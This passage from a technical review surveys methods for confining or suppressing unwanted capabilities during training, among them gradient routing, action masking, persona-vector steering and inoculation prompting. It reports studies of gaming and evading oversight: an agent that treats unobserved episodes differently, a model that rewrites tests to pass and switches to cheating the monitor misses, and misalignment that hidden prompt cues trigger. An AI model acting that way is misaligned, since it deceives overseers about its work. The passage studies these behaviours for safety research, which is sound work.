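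They also used gradient routing in reinforcement learning, with an agent on a 5-by-5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost. The developer wants the agent to go to the diamond, but can see which one it reached only in some episodes. The agent, however, can tell which squares are under oversight. Its network contains two modules, or experts, one for each object, and a gate that mixes their outputs. When an episode with oversight ends at the diamond, only the diamond expert learns from it, and when it ends at the ghost, only the ghost expert does. The gate learns to select the matching expert. Episodes without oversight train the whole network as usual.

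After training, the developer uses only the diamond expert. With oversight in 5% of cases, it did about as well as the other methods with six times as much oversight, and it was still useful at 1%. An agent trained with ordinary rewards and penalties learned to avoid the ghost under oversight and to go to nearby ghosts otherwise. The method is appealing by comparison because it never rewards the agent for treating overseen cases differently. But the grid is very simple, and Cloud and colleagues note that the method requires the remaining module to behave sensibly by itself, which won't be true in general.

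### Deleting a region changes the network after all

The diamond expert alone is not the network that ran in training. The same is true of any network that remains after a developer uses gradient routing to collect a capability in one region and then deletes that region, and the deletion can raise the loss substantially. Cloud and colleagues sent the gradients for 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss on biology texts by 1.687 and the loss on general web text by even more, 1.939.

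The general loss mostly recovered after 32 steps of training on web text. Cloud and colleagues then tried to restore the biology knowledge by training on two biology examples. Afterwards, the biology loss was still 0.182 above its original value, compared with 0.032 for general text. So the routing had a selective effect, but the network a developer would deploy had needed retraining after the deletion, and an analysis made before the deletion would not automatically apply to it.

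In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) studied why deletion does so much harm. They tried to confine memorized text to certain neurons by letting repeated passages update only those neurons and other passages update only the rest. The model predicted new text worse than an ordinary one even before they deleted anything. Deleting the memorization neurons made its predictions worse still, and deletion did more damage as training went on. All the neurons take part in every forward pass, so the general ones learn to work with what the memorization neurons add, even though the two groups never learn from the same passage. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation and prove that it happens in a simplified linear network.

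Their masks were stricter than those of Cloud and colleagues, who let ordinary text update the whole language model. This strictness probably accounts for some of the poor generalization, since no neurons could learn from all the data. But the underlying problem remains, because gradient descent doesn't optimize a network to cope with a deletion that never happens in training.

The obvious remedy is to run part of the training in the form that will be deployed. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, treat their data in three ways:

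- Examples labelled as unwanted pass through the whole network but update only the reserved parameters.
- Examples labelled as harmless pass through the network with the reserved parameters set to zero, as they will be after deletion.
- Unlabelled examples train the whole network normally.

Setting parameters to zero changes the forward pass, so a method that does this is not purely a gradient constraint. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology by zeroing parameters. At any given level of general performance, it was worse at biology than models trained on data with the biology articles filtered out. The compute penalty was about 5 or 6% of the training compute. Relearning biology took 350 steps, as many as for a model trained without biology and its neighbouring subjects. A model that was made to unlearn biology only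 after training needed 50. The knowledge therefore seems to have been largely absent from the remaining parameters, not merely suppressed.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to models of up to 5 billion parameters. They add a small module to every MLP block for each sensitive subject, such as virology or cybersecurity. General text usually runs through the core alone, but sometimes a random module is switched on too, so the core learns to work with or without one. At every size, switching off the modules gave nearly the same losses as training a separate model without the sensitive data. Roland and colleagues ran the 2 and 5 billion parameter models only once each, and they don't know how later stages such as instruction tuning would affect the separation. They say Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, has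 not applied the method to its production models.

Some tasks seem to require more of this training in the network's deployed form than others. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies gradient routing to reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way the developer did not intend. The main experiment trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to solve arithmetic puzzles by returning a solution and the code that tests it. The model could cheat by rewriting the test. An automatic monitor detected tests that always pass, but missed tests from which the model had removed the check that the solution used each number once.

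Ward and colleagues trained a model on puzzles, using a monitor that caught only some of its cheating. When they penalized the cheating that was caught, the model switched to a kind the monitor missed and used it in about 26% of answers. With gradient routing, flagged answers updated only a set of extra neurons that could later be deleted. The model cheated in up to 38% of answers with those neurons in place, but almost never after they were deleted. After the deletion, it also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the starting model on a version where cheating is impossible. In a control where every answer trained all the extra neurons, the model still cheated in about 22% of answers after the same deletion, so the routing itself helped reduce the cheating.

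During these runs, Ward and colleagues also trained the deployed form on separate coding problems. Leaving out this training made no significant difference to results on the arithmetic puzzles. In six toy environments with a much smaller model, however, leaving out the corresponding step reduced performance on the intended task to nearly zero in two environments and below that of the untrained model in a third.

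Ward and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to imitate recorded solutions to programming tasks, half of which cheated. When a prompt told it to cheat, the routed model never did so on 99 test tasks. The model without this training and one trained only on honest solutions each cheated about 30% of the time. Without the prompt, models trained with most methods rarely cheated, so that comparison is not very informative. Each model was also trained only once.

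A capability that a model already has is harder to separate. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) worked with mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many small networks called experts. They copied the experts that hazardous text activated most relative to general text. They then used hazardous text to update only the copies, and trained the original experts on general text with the copies switched off. On a 35 billion parameter model, removing the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on the general test MMLU by less than 3 points. But some of the knowledge remained in the original experts and in parameters that the method had never updated, so Jin and colleagues then applied a conventional unlearning step.

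### Why a few labels can be enough

A developer who has labels for the unwanted examples can leave those examples out of training. This works well when the labels are complete, but any unlabelled examples that remain teach the capability to the whole network. Gradient routing works better when labels are missing. With half of the data labelled, Roland and colleagues found that their model, with its modules removed, predicted the sensitive subjects only as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for a model trained on filtered data.

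Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Labelled examples create useful features in the reserved region. These features also help predict related unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to correct. The rest of the network is therefore less likely to learn the same features.

A two-weight network makes this concrete. Let the output on biology texts be (r + f)x, where f is the reserved weight, r is the weight that will remain, and the target is x. Both start at zero. Labelled examples update only f, while unlabelled ones update both equally. If a share p of the examples is labelled, r grows at 1 − p times the rate of f, and training stops when they add up to 1:

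f = 1/(2 − p), r = (1 − p)/(2 − p)

With half of the examples labelled, f ends at 2/3 and r at 1/3, so deleting f removes two thirds of the output. If the developer had instead discarded the labelled half, training on the unlabelled half would have raised r to 1. Deeper networks may do better than this linear example, because a region that already has relevant features can learn related ones more easily.

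Shilov and colleagues measured much less leakage when they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. They left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model would after training on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, although all of these models are tiny by current standards.

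The evidence for absorption as the mechanism is mixed. The effect disappeared in a design where only one expert per layer takes part in each forward pass, which supports absorption because the reserved expert in that design can't reduce the error on unlabelled examples. Shilov and colleagues also found that unlabelled Spanish text produced larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than in the others. But the other parameters received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size doesn't fully explain where the knowledge is stored. Ward and colleagues did not find a strong separation of this kind in exploratory experiments, and they describe their evidence for absorption as weak.

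In reinforcement learning, a model that already gets a high score from detected cheating gains little by trying other kinds, so the undetected kinds may never appear in training. This simpler explanation would account for the result on the arithmetic puzzles without any absorption, but not for the results in toy environments where undetected cheating continued throughout training and the deletion still reduced it.

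Most of the language-model experiments removed labels at random, which is an easy case because the labelled and unlabelled examples are alike. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of example. In Ward and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the monitors detected only some forms of cheating, and this was enough to suppress the others. But Ward and colleagues warn that the method fails if what the removable region learns from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating.

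## Masks, added vectors and prompts used only in training

Masks, added vectors and prompts change the forward pass, so training adjusts the parameters to work with something that the deployed network won't have. The simplest case is a sum. Suppose the training data call for an output t, the constraint supplies s, and the weights supply the rest, w. Training stops when

w + s = t, so w = t − s

When the developer removes the constraint, the network outputs t − s. The weights never learned to produce s because the constraint supplied it during training, leaving no error to correct.

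Whether this is a fault depends on what s is. An agent that receives a list of legal moves throughout training may never learn which moves are legal, which it will need to know once the list is gone. But a developer can also supply something unwanted, such as a tendency to flatter users, in the hope that the weights learn everything else in the data.

A large network can also learn the unwanted behaviour and link it to the context in which it appeared, so that the behaviour stays hidden until a similar context occurs. The sum does not include this possibility.

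### Masking invalid actions

An agent that learns a game by reinforcement learning often has a fixed menu of actions, many of which the rules forbid at any given moment. Its network gives each action a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

An action mask replaces the logits of invalid actions with a huge negative number, so the agent practically never picks them. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, work through an example with four actions whose logits all start at 1. Suppose the agent picks the first action and receives a reward of 1. The gradient that makes this action more likely is 1 − πᵢ for the chosen action and −πᵢ for each of the others:

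- Without a mask: (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25)
- With the third action masked: (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33)

The mask overwrites the third logit, so changing that logit has no effect on the probabilities and its gradient is zero. One step of size 1 gives logits of 1.67, 0.67, 1 and 0.67. If the developer removes the mask at this point, the invalid action has a probability of 0.23, compared with 0.16 for each of the two valid actions that the agent didn't pick. (In a real network the logits share weights, so the third one would drift as the others change, but no error would correct the drift.)

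Huang and Ontañón tested removing a mask in μRTS, a small strategy game. The agent earns one point when a worker harvests a resource and another when the worker brings it to a base. An episode lasts at most 200 steps, and the task counts as solved at a total reward (return) of 40. For every action, the agent must select a unit by its location, and usually only two locations hold a unit it can command, out of 16 on the smallest map and 576 on the largest. During training, the mask ruled out the others.

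The table gives averages over four training runs. The two middle columns count wrong selections per episode after the mask was removed. The last column shows results for agents that trained without a mask and lost a little reward for every invalid action, using the best of four penalty sizes (one of them zero).

| Map | Return with mask | Return, mask removed | Invalid units selected | Units of another owner selected | Best return with penalty |
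|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 | 40.00 | 33.53 | 63.57 | 17.57 | 40.00 |
| 10×10 | 40.00 | 25.93 | 128.76 | 7.75 | 0.50 |
| 16×16 | 40.00 | 17.32 | 165.12 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 24×24 | 40.00 | 17.37 | 150.06 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

With the mask, the agents get the same return on every map, so these returns don't measure how much the agents depend on it. Without the mask, the agent on the largest map spent about 150 of its 200 steps on invalid selections.

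A penalty directly trains the agent to avoid invalid actions. If the agent in the four-action example picks the third action and receives −1, the gradient lowers that action's logit by 0.75. On the smallest map, agents with a penalty of 0.01 solved the task and made almost no invalid selections. On the larger maps, most penalized agents also learned to avoid invalid selections, but hardly anything else. A penalty of 1 gave a return of zero even on the smallest map, apparently because it discouraged the agent from exploring.

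Huang and Ontañón consider the loss less severe than the drop in returns might suggest. On the three larger maps, agents trained with a mask still did far better after losing it than agents that never had one. The agents that lost the mask seem to have still known how to harvest, and to have mainly lacked knowledge of which units they could command.

Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms*, found a much larger drop in performance. They trained three kinds of network on Craftax, a crafting and exploration game with 43 actions. Average returns were between 30.4 and 45.6 with the mask, and fell to −0.9 for all three without it. In a simple corridor task, returns fell from 0.9 or 1.0 to between 0.1 and 0.3. The drop may have been smaller in μRTS because Huang and Ontañón masked only the choice of which unit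 to command or attack, so their agents still had to learn which types of action and which directions were possible.

Zabounidis and colleagues also compared the networks' activations in states where a given action was valid with those in states where it was invalid. In masked agents the correlation between the two was about 0.8 or higher, so the network barely distinguished them. To address this, they added an output that learns to predict which actions are valid, and whose loss also trains the shared layers. This lowered the correlation to about 0.4. The deployed agent still uses a mask, but it produces the mask itself from these predictions. On Craftax, the largest gain came with the network that had scored 45.6, which now reached 48.8 with the true mask and 43.2 with its predicted one.

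Training without a mask from the start gave 43.9 on the same network, so the mask improved final returns only slightly. But the mask avoids a problem early in training. Without it, gradient descent keeps lowering the logit of an action such as descending a staircase, which is invalid almost everywhere. Because the states share weights, the logit also falls at staircases the agent has not reached yet. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the action's probability there is at most e^(−K)/n, where n is the number of actions and K grows with every update. In Craftax the probability fell from 1/43, or about 0.023, to less than 0.0001 within 50 million frames.

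A safety shield is a program that checks each action the agent proposes and blocks unsafe ones, much as a mask blocks illegal ones. Zabounidis and colleagues' mask was partly a shield, since they classed catastrophic actions, such as walking into lava, as invalid along with impossible ones. They don't report the two kinds separately, so it is unclear how much of the collapse came from catastrophic actions.

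The gradients suggest that whether an agent learns to avoid a blocked action depends largely on how training treats that action. If the action is left out of the softmax, the agent gets no reason to avoid it. Huang and Ontañón also tried a "naive" mask, which blocks invalid actions but computes the gradient as though no mask existed. This is the first of the two gradients above, and it lowers the invalid action's logit by 0.25 whenever a valid action earns a reward. These agents solved the task on most maps, although their behaviour changed much more abruptly from one update to the next. Huang and Ontañón didn't run them without the mask, which would have been the interesting test for a shield.

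### Adding a trait's vector during fine-tuning

Preventative steering deliberately creates the same kind of gap. A persona vector v is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait such as sycophancy or hallucination. During fine-tuning, the developer replaces an activation h with h + cv, where c sets the strength, and removes the vector afterwards. If the training data display the trait, the vector already accounts for some of it, so the weights have less to learn.

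In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) summarize the original persona-vector experiments as showing that preventative steering suppresses traits the training data would normally induce, while largely preserving MMLU scores. They then examine whether a model can learn new facts without becoming more prone to hallucination. True facts that were absent from a model's earlier training can look much like fabrications to it, so training on them can lead it to state things in which it has low confidence.

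Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 events from after its training data ended, each in 20 phrasings, raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6% to 93%, but the model also hallucinated more. Adding the hallucination vector during fine-tuning, at a strength of 1.25, kept hallucination at its original level even after the vector was removed, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Subtracting the vector from the activations of the model trained without it also removed the extra hallucination, but accuracy fell to 37%.

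If the data don't display the trait at all, the sum at the start of this section suggests that training with the vector should not only keep the model from learning the trait but also leave it below its original level of the trait once the vector is removed. Let t be the change in the trait needed to fit the data. If the model trains on its own answers, t is zero, so w = −s, which means the weights have to cancel the vector during training and still push against the trait after the vector is gone.

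In their second experiment, Chen and Arditi trained the model on ordinary medical answers and on answers it had generated itself, neither of which induces the traits. When they added the vector during training, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their original levels to about zero, while "evil" stayed near zero, where it had started. This means that preventative steering can train a model against a trait as well as keep it from learning one, which a developer may well welcome.

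*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, the November 2026 audit described earlier, found much weaker suppression. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the traits from 4–34% to 89–100% across three models. At the greatest steering strength, 3, hallucination was still at 70% or more on every model, and sycophancy was between 28% and 76%. In terms of the sum, the vector supplied only part of what fitting the data required. One possible reason is that the audit added the vector at a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi added it at every layer. The training data also differed.

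Refusals changed, especially with the hallucination vector, while capability scores barely moved. For hallucination, most of the change in refusals came at strengths up to 1.25, when hallucination was still above 96%. For sycophancy, the safety tests gave conflicting results. On the 14-billion-parameter model, for example, the success rate of HarmBench attacks ended where it started, while compliance with XSTest's unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59%.

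Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusals by itself. Without the vector, attacks on the Llama model succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 8% after training on the sycophancy data. The hallucination vector's large effect on refusals has at least two possible explanations. The vector may have supplied the willingness to comply, so that the weights did not learn it. Or the weights may have learned to counteract the vector, making the model more cautious than the original. The original model's attack success rate would help to distinguish these explanations, but the audit measured that rate only for the fine-tuned models. Each setting was also run only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

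A model might also have learned the trait but express it only when the vector is present. Users can't add a vector to a model's activations, though a prompt that shifts the activations in a similar direction might have some of the same effect. An obvious test is to add the same vector to the finished and original models and see whether the finished one shows the trait more strongly. Neither Chen and Arditi nor the audit reports this test.

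### Removing a concept's directions during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes directions away instead of adding one. The developer first finds a set of directions that stand for the unwanted concept. If V is a matrix whose columns are these directions, at right angles to one another and of length 1, training replaces each activation h with

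h′ = h − VVᵀh

This deletes the part of h that lies along the directions and stops gradients from passing through them, so training has to reduce the loss without using the concept. After training, the developer restores the directions.

Like the masked weight in the toy network, the weights that read from the chosen directions receive no gradient and stay roughly as they were. There is therefore a good case that the model did not learn the behaviour through those directions. But it may have learned the behaviour through others, and the new weights are never tested during training with the chosen directions active again.

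CAFT changes both the activations and the gradients, and experiments that tested the two changes separately had different results on two models. In one model, deleting the activations while letting the gradients through worked almost as well as the full method. In the other, this did nothing to reduce misalignment, but blocking only the gradients recovered most of the benefit. Nobody seems to know how to predict which result a given model will show. Like gradient routing, a method that blocks only the gradients leaves the forward pass unchanged, so it avoids the mismatch between training and deployment.

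*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared CAFT with preventative steering, inoculation prompting and other methods in nine settings, each with one trait to keep and one to suppress. On average, CAFT offered a worse trade-off between the two than steering or prompting did, but the uncertainty was large and the ranking varied between settings.

### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

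In inoculation prompting, the developer leaves the training examples unchanged but adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then omits that instruction when the model is used. *Inoculation Prompting* illustrates this with math answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. Ordinary fine-tuning on these answers teaches both habits. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on them with an instruction to respond in all capitals, it later wrote Spanish without capitals in 96 to 100% of its answers. When the instruction asked for Spanish instead, the model wrote English in all capitals in 75% of its answers under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant. Be concise." but in only 35% without "Be concise."

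The main application is reducing emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong inoculation prompt reduced the rate of such answers from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Riché and colleagues cite a 75–90% reduction in misalignment caused by reward hacking in production reinforcement learning.

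The mechanism works only if the prompt elicits the trait. *Inoculation Prompting* tests this in a two-stage experiment. A model first learned to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob", then trained on German answers. When the second stage used the ordinary prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model began to answer in German under the Bob prompt too. It kept answering in Spanish under the Bob prompt when the second stage used "You are Alice", because that prompt already produced German and left little to learn. In a model that had skipped the first stage, the Alice prompt did not stop German from spreading.

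This dependence also limits inoculation. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher, hoping to teach it French but not the cipher. Inoculation did not prevent the model from learning the cipher, because the original model could not write it on request. Inoculation also failed with hate speech, which the model refused to produce even when the prompt asked for it.

Keeping a model from learning a behavior doesn't teach it what to do instead. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this point about users' false claims. A model that has stopped agreeing with a false claim still has to reject it and give the right answer. On a test about greatest common divisors, inoculation rarely produced such corrections.

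### Unlearned and conditional traits

Users write prompts but not masks or vectors, so a deployed model may receive a prompt close to the one used in training. It therefore matters a great deal whether the model never learned the trait or learned it for that context.

The earlier sum needs another term to show the difference. Let e be how strongly the prompt elicits the trait before training, b what the model learns in general, and k what it learns only for contexts like the training prompt. If the data show the trait at full strength, training ends when

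b + k + e = 1

Both b and k are active on every training example, so if they start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally, to (1 − e)/2. A prompt with e = 0.8 gives b = k = 0.1, and the trait is then at 0.1 without the prompt and at full strength with it. An irrelevant prompt has e = 0, which gives b = k = 0.5, so it halves the trait in ordinary use even though it supplies none of it.

Bringing the trait back with the original prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything, since much of what returns may be e. Prompts that did not elicit the trait before training are more informative. *Inoculation Prompting* reports results for models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. These models seemed well behaved after training, but with the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they gave misaligned answers a small fraction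 of the time. The original model, which served as the control, gave none with the same prompt. In models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, even "You write secure code" brought some misalignment back.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same pattern after inoculation on three datasets: insecure code, obvious lies and a Hitler persona. Harmless prompts that resembled the inoculation prompt in form triggered misalignment, as did prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the training answers came from the model itself or included written reasoning. With inoculation prompting, then, the misalignment is at least partly learned conditionally.

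However, some of this conditionality may have little to do with the inoculation prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, with no such prompt. Its answers to standard questions looked aligned, but 22.3% were misaligned when a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Models apparently pick up whatever cues accompany bad examples, including inoculation prompts.

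Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, trained models with fixed prompts unrelated to the traits, such as a fact about Venus. In some settings these prompts suppressed the traits partly or completely, as the k term predicts. In the Spanish and capitals setting they made the traits generalize better, which the k term doesn't predict. They also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rewordings, which should make it harder to tie a trait to one phrase. The wanted trait usually recovered, but in most settings the unwanted one did too. They conclude, from one run per condition, that some of the reported benefit of inoculation comes from the difference between training and test prompts, and that the amount varies with the setting.

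But the conditional reading does not explain everything. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that prompts that elicit the trait protect better than placebo prompts, and that some protection remains even when the inoculation prompt is present at test time. If the model had learned the trait in full and only made it conditional on the prompt, the prompt should have brought all of it back. The most plausible reading is that a good prompt reduces how much of the trait the model learns and ties much of the rest to a context.

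Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, try to control what the trait is tied to. They assume the developer has a few clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one. In their main experiments, clean examples made up 5% of the training set. They repeated these examples to fill a quarter of training, paired them with varied prompts that don't ask for the unwanted trait, and kept the inoculation prompt on everything else. Across six pairs of traits, the models showed less of the unwanted trait in ordinary contexts than with standard inoculation, and kept more of the wanted one. Repeating the clean examples under the inoculation prompt helped less, so the improvement came partly from the varied prompts.

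In the toy sum, the clean examples force b to zero, so k rises to 1 − e. The trait disappears from ordinary use but becomes more firmly tied to the prompt. Consistent with this, Dymkiewicz and colleagues' models still showed the trait when a prompt explicitly asked for it. Replacing some of the answers under the inoculation prompt with clean ones weakened this effect roughly in proportion, so replacing half of them left about half of the trait. Dymkiewicz and colleagues also tied the trait to a secret password, which a developer could delete from users' requests before they reach the model. This is useful for controlling access to the trait, but it relies on the model having it.

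Riché and colleagues instead replace the inoculation prompt, which users could type, with an adapter, a set of small add-on matrices. They train this adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait, then freeze it and train a second adapter on the actual task while the first is attached. Only the second adapter goes into the deployed model, so users have no access to the first.

The adapter worked where prompts had failed, including on the cipher, because an adapter can be trained to produce a trait even if the original model can't produce it on request. A random adapter of the same size suppressed nothing, and one trained on an unrelated trait suppressed less than one trained on the right trait. That last result may be another case of conditioning on an irrelevant cue.

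Riché and colleagues then looked for hidden triggers in three settings, using prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. Models trained with inoculation prompting showed the trait under such prompts, while models trained with the basic adapter showed no more of it than the original model did. An automated search for harmful answers found no new triggers. Among these methods, the basic adapter probably has the strongest evidence that the trait was not learned, although Riché and colleagues call the automated search weak evidence because an untried trigger could still exist. They also built a version in which learned gates adjust both adapters during training, which preserved more of the wanted trait. With the gates and the first adapter removed, some of those models responded to the trigger prompts,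 though less than models trained with inoculation prompting.

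## Connections cut during training and restored afterwards

In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trains an adapter while most of the connections around it are cut, so that a language model learns to perform one chosen task through the few that remain. The other connections are then restored. The paper tests the model both with the connections cut and with them restored, so the results bear directly on whether the structure survives.

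The aim is a circuit small enough to check exhaustively. Researchers normally search for circuits in a model with fixed weights, and they often find circuits with hundreds of connections. A computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 connections, but it can't test all 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets of a circuit with 400.

### Rank, prune, heal, and accept or restore

The method treats the model as a graph. The token embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs write to the residual stream, and later layers and the final output read from it. An edge joins a writer to a later reader. The graph has 2,041 edges for GPT-2 small and 43,993 for Qwen3-4B.

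Every prompt has a corrupted version with the same form that no longer implies the same answer. In indirect object identification, one of the tasks, the model should continue "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to" with "Ann". The corrupted version could have a third person give the book, so that either name would fit.

Let a_w be what writer w contributes on the clean prompt and ã_w what it contributes on the corrupted one. Reader r then receives

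x_r = Σ_w [ z_wr · a_w + (1 − z_wr) · ã_w ]

where the gate z_wr is 1 for an open edge and 0 for a closed one. A closed edge therefore still carries a realistic activation, but from the wrong prompt. Zeros would be unlike anything the model normally receives, so it would be hard to tell whether an edge mattered or the model had merely met unfamiliar input. Interchange intervention training uses similar swaps, but there a causal model supplies the target, while here the target is the original model's own output.

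The procedure starts with every edge open and a fresh adapter, and repeats four steps:

1. Rank. A method called EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much closing each open edge would change the output.
2. Prune. The program closes the 30% of open edges with the lowest estimates.
3. Heal. With those edges closed, it trains the adapter for up to 500 steps to reproduce the original model's output probabilities on clean prompts. The original weights stay frozen.
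4. Accept or restore. If the result passes a check on held-out data, the program keeps it. Otherwise it returns to the last accepted state and tries a cut half as large, down to 5%.

The check covers the open model as well as the reduced one. If φ stands for the adapter's parameters, z for the current gates and **1** for a graph with every gate open, the conditions are

acc(z, φ) ≥ acc_full − 0.05

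acc(**1**, φ) ≥ acc_full − 0.05

ρ(φ) ≤ 1.05

acc_full is the accuracy of the full graph before any cut. ρ is the ratio of the open model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to the original model's on 320 varied prompts.

Healing computes its loss only on the reduced graph and never runs the open model, so gradient descent does not directly optimize the open model's performance. The check only rejects adapters that break the open model. Senthil Kumar also tried training the gates and the adapter together, without the step-by-step loop. In 20 of 32 settings, this produced no circuit that preserved both accuracy and general capability, and in 11 of those 20 it failed the perplexity limit.

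A model can meet the accuracy conditions even if it contains a duplicated route. In the toy network, lifting the mask raised the output from x to 1.3x. If only the sign of the output mattered, this change would not affect accuracy. Likewise, a condensed model could meet the conditions while carrying the answer through both the circuit and the restored edges.

Comparing full output distributions is more sensitive. The median divergence (zero means identical probabilities) between the reduced and the open adapted model was 0.048 for indirect objects, 0.081 and 0.089 for two other tasks, and 0.254 for subject-verb agreement. The two forms therefore give similar but not identical outputs on most tasks.

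### Smaller circuits

Senthil Kumar tested four tasks on eight models with up to 4 billion parameters, and ran each of the 32 combinations three times. The tasks covered indirect objects, agreement, induction (continuing a repeated pair of tokens), and filling in an argument name in a Python function's documentation. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuits were smaller than those from the best search with frozen weights at comparable accuracy. The average reduction was 8.1-fold.

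Most of this came from changing the weights. Without healing, the same loop gave larger circuits in 29 of 32 settings, 7.4 times larger on average. Cutting gradually also mattered for the smallest circuits. When Senthil Kumar cut straight to a final size of 16 edges or fewer and then healed for up to 2,000 steps, median accuracy was 0.026, compared with 0.965 for the full procedure.

Training seems to concentrate a mechanism that already existed in the original model. In the median case, a search of the original model found a circuit containing all of the condensed circuit's edges, compared with 8% expected by chance. But training also changed the weights, so an edge may not carry the same information as before.

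### Evidence from the open model

Senthil Kumar tested whether the open model relies on the circuit by opening every edge and then closing only those in the circuit. The control closed the same number of random edges instead. The test presumably used the adapted weights, since the procedure returns a circuit and its adapter together, but Senthil Kumar does not say so explicitly.

The table gives medians. The last column, from a different test described below, shows how much smaller the circuit found by an ordinary search was in the adapted model than in the original.

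| Task | Accuracy, all edges open | Circuit closed | Random edges closed | Reduction found by ordinary search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 16× |
| Agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 4× |
| Induction | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 8× |
| Documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 2× |

If the restored edges had taken over the task, closing the circuit would have done little damage. But other parts of the model may still be able to find the answer, despite the two zeros. On these tasks the corrupted prompt implies a different answer, so closing the circuit pushes the output towards that answer. For example, if the circuit adds 3 to the right answer's score and another route adds 1, closing the circuit could change the 3 to −3. The total would then be −2, and the model would answer wrongly even though the other route favoured the right answer. The same effect explains how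 accuracy on agreement can fall to 0.22 when guessing would give 0.50.

The indirect-object result is easier to interpret because its corrupted prompt favours neither name. A closed circuit therefore contributes roughly nothing, and another route contributing 1 would be enough to produce the correct answer. The accuracy of 0.52 is close to guessing, so the open model probably has no strong, fully separate route to the answer. There could still be an alternative route that shares some early edges with the circuit, since closing those edges would disable both.

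Removing random edges is also a weak control, because most edges in such a graph matter little. Li and Subramani used a stricter control, ablating another task's circuit, but Senthil Kumar's removal test did not include one.

After condensing each task, Senthil Kumar used the ordinary search, which changes no weights, to look for circuits for all four tasks in both the adapted and the original models. Only the trained task became easier to localize. For the other tasks, the median change was a factor of 1.0 (no change) in all twelve combinations, although 58 of the 288 measurements were above 1, mostly on the agreement task.

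This is probably the best evidence that the structure survives. The search ranks the edges of the complete adapted model without being given a list of those that training kept, yet it finds a smaller circuit. However, it scores each candidate circuit with the other edges closed, so the result shows that a small circuit is enough for the task in the adapted model, but not how much the other edges contribute when they are active.

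As a control for healing, Senthil Kumar ran the healing step with every edge open and measured the participation ratio, which estimates how many edges share the influence on the output. Its median final value was 0.99 times the starting value, so healing without pruning did not concentrate influence in fewer edges. This control is less informative than it might seem, because the runs began with the original models and fresh adapters, not with condensed models. A fresh adapter changes nothing, so the model already matches its target and healing has no error to correct. Measuring the same ratio in condensed models with their edges restored would have given better evidence about whether the structure survives.

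Earlier research identified attention heads in GPT-2 that keep the model from repeating the subject's name. Senthil Kumar used an interchange intervention to change the information these heads pass on, then checked whether the answer changed as the published account predicts. It did in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit, 73.5% in a frozen circuit of matched accuracy and 64.5% in the unmodified model. This comparison also omits the adapted model with every edge open, which is the form a developer would deploy.

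### Routes alongside the circuit

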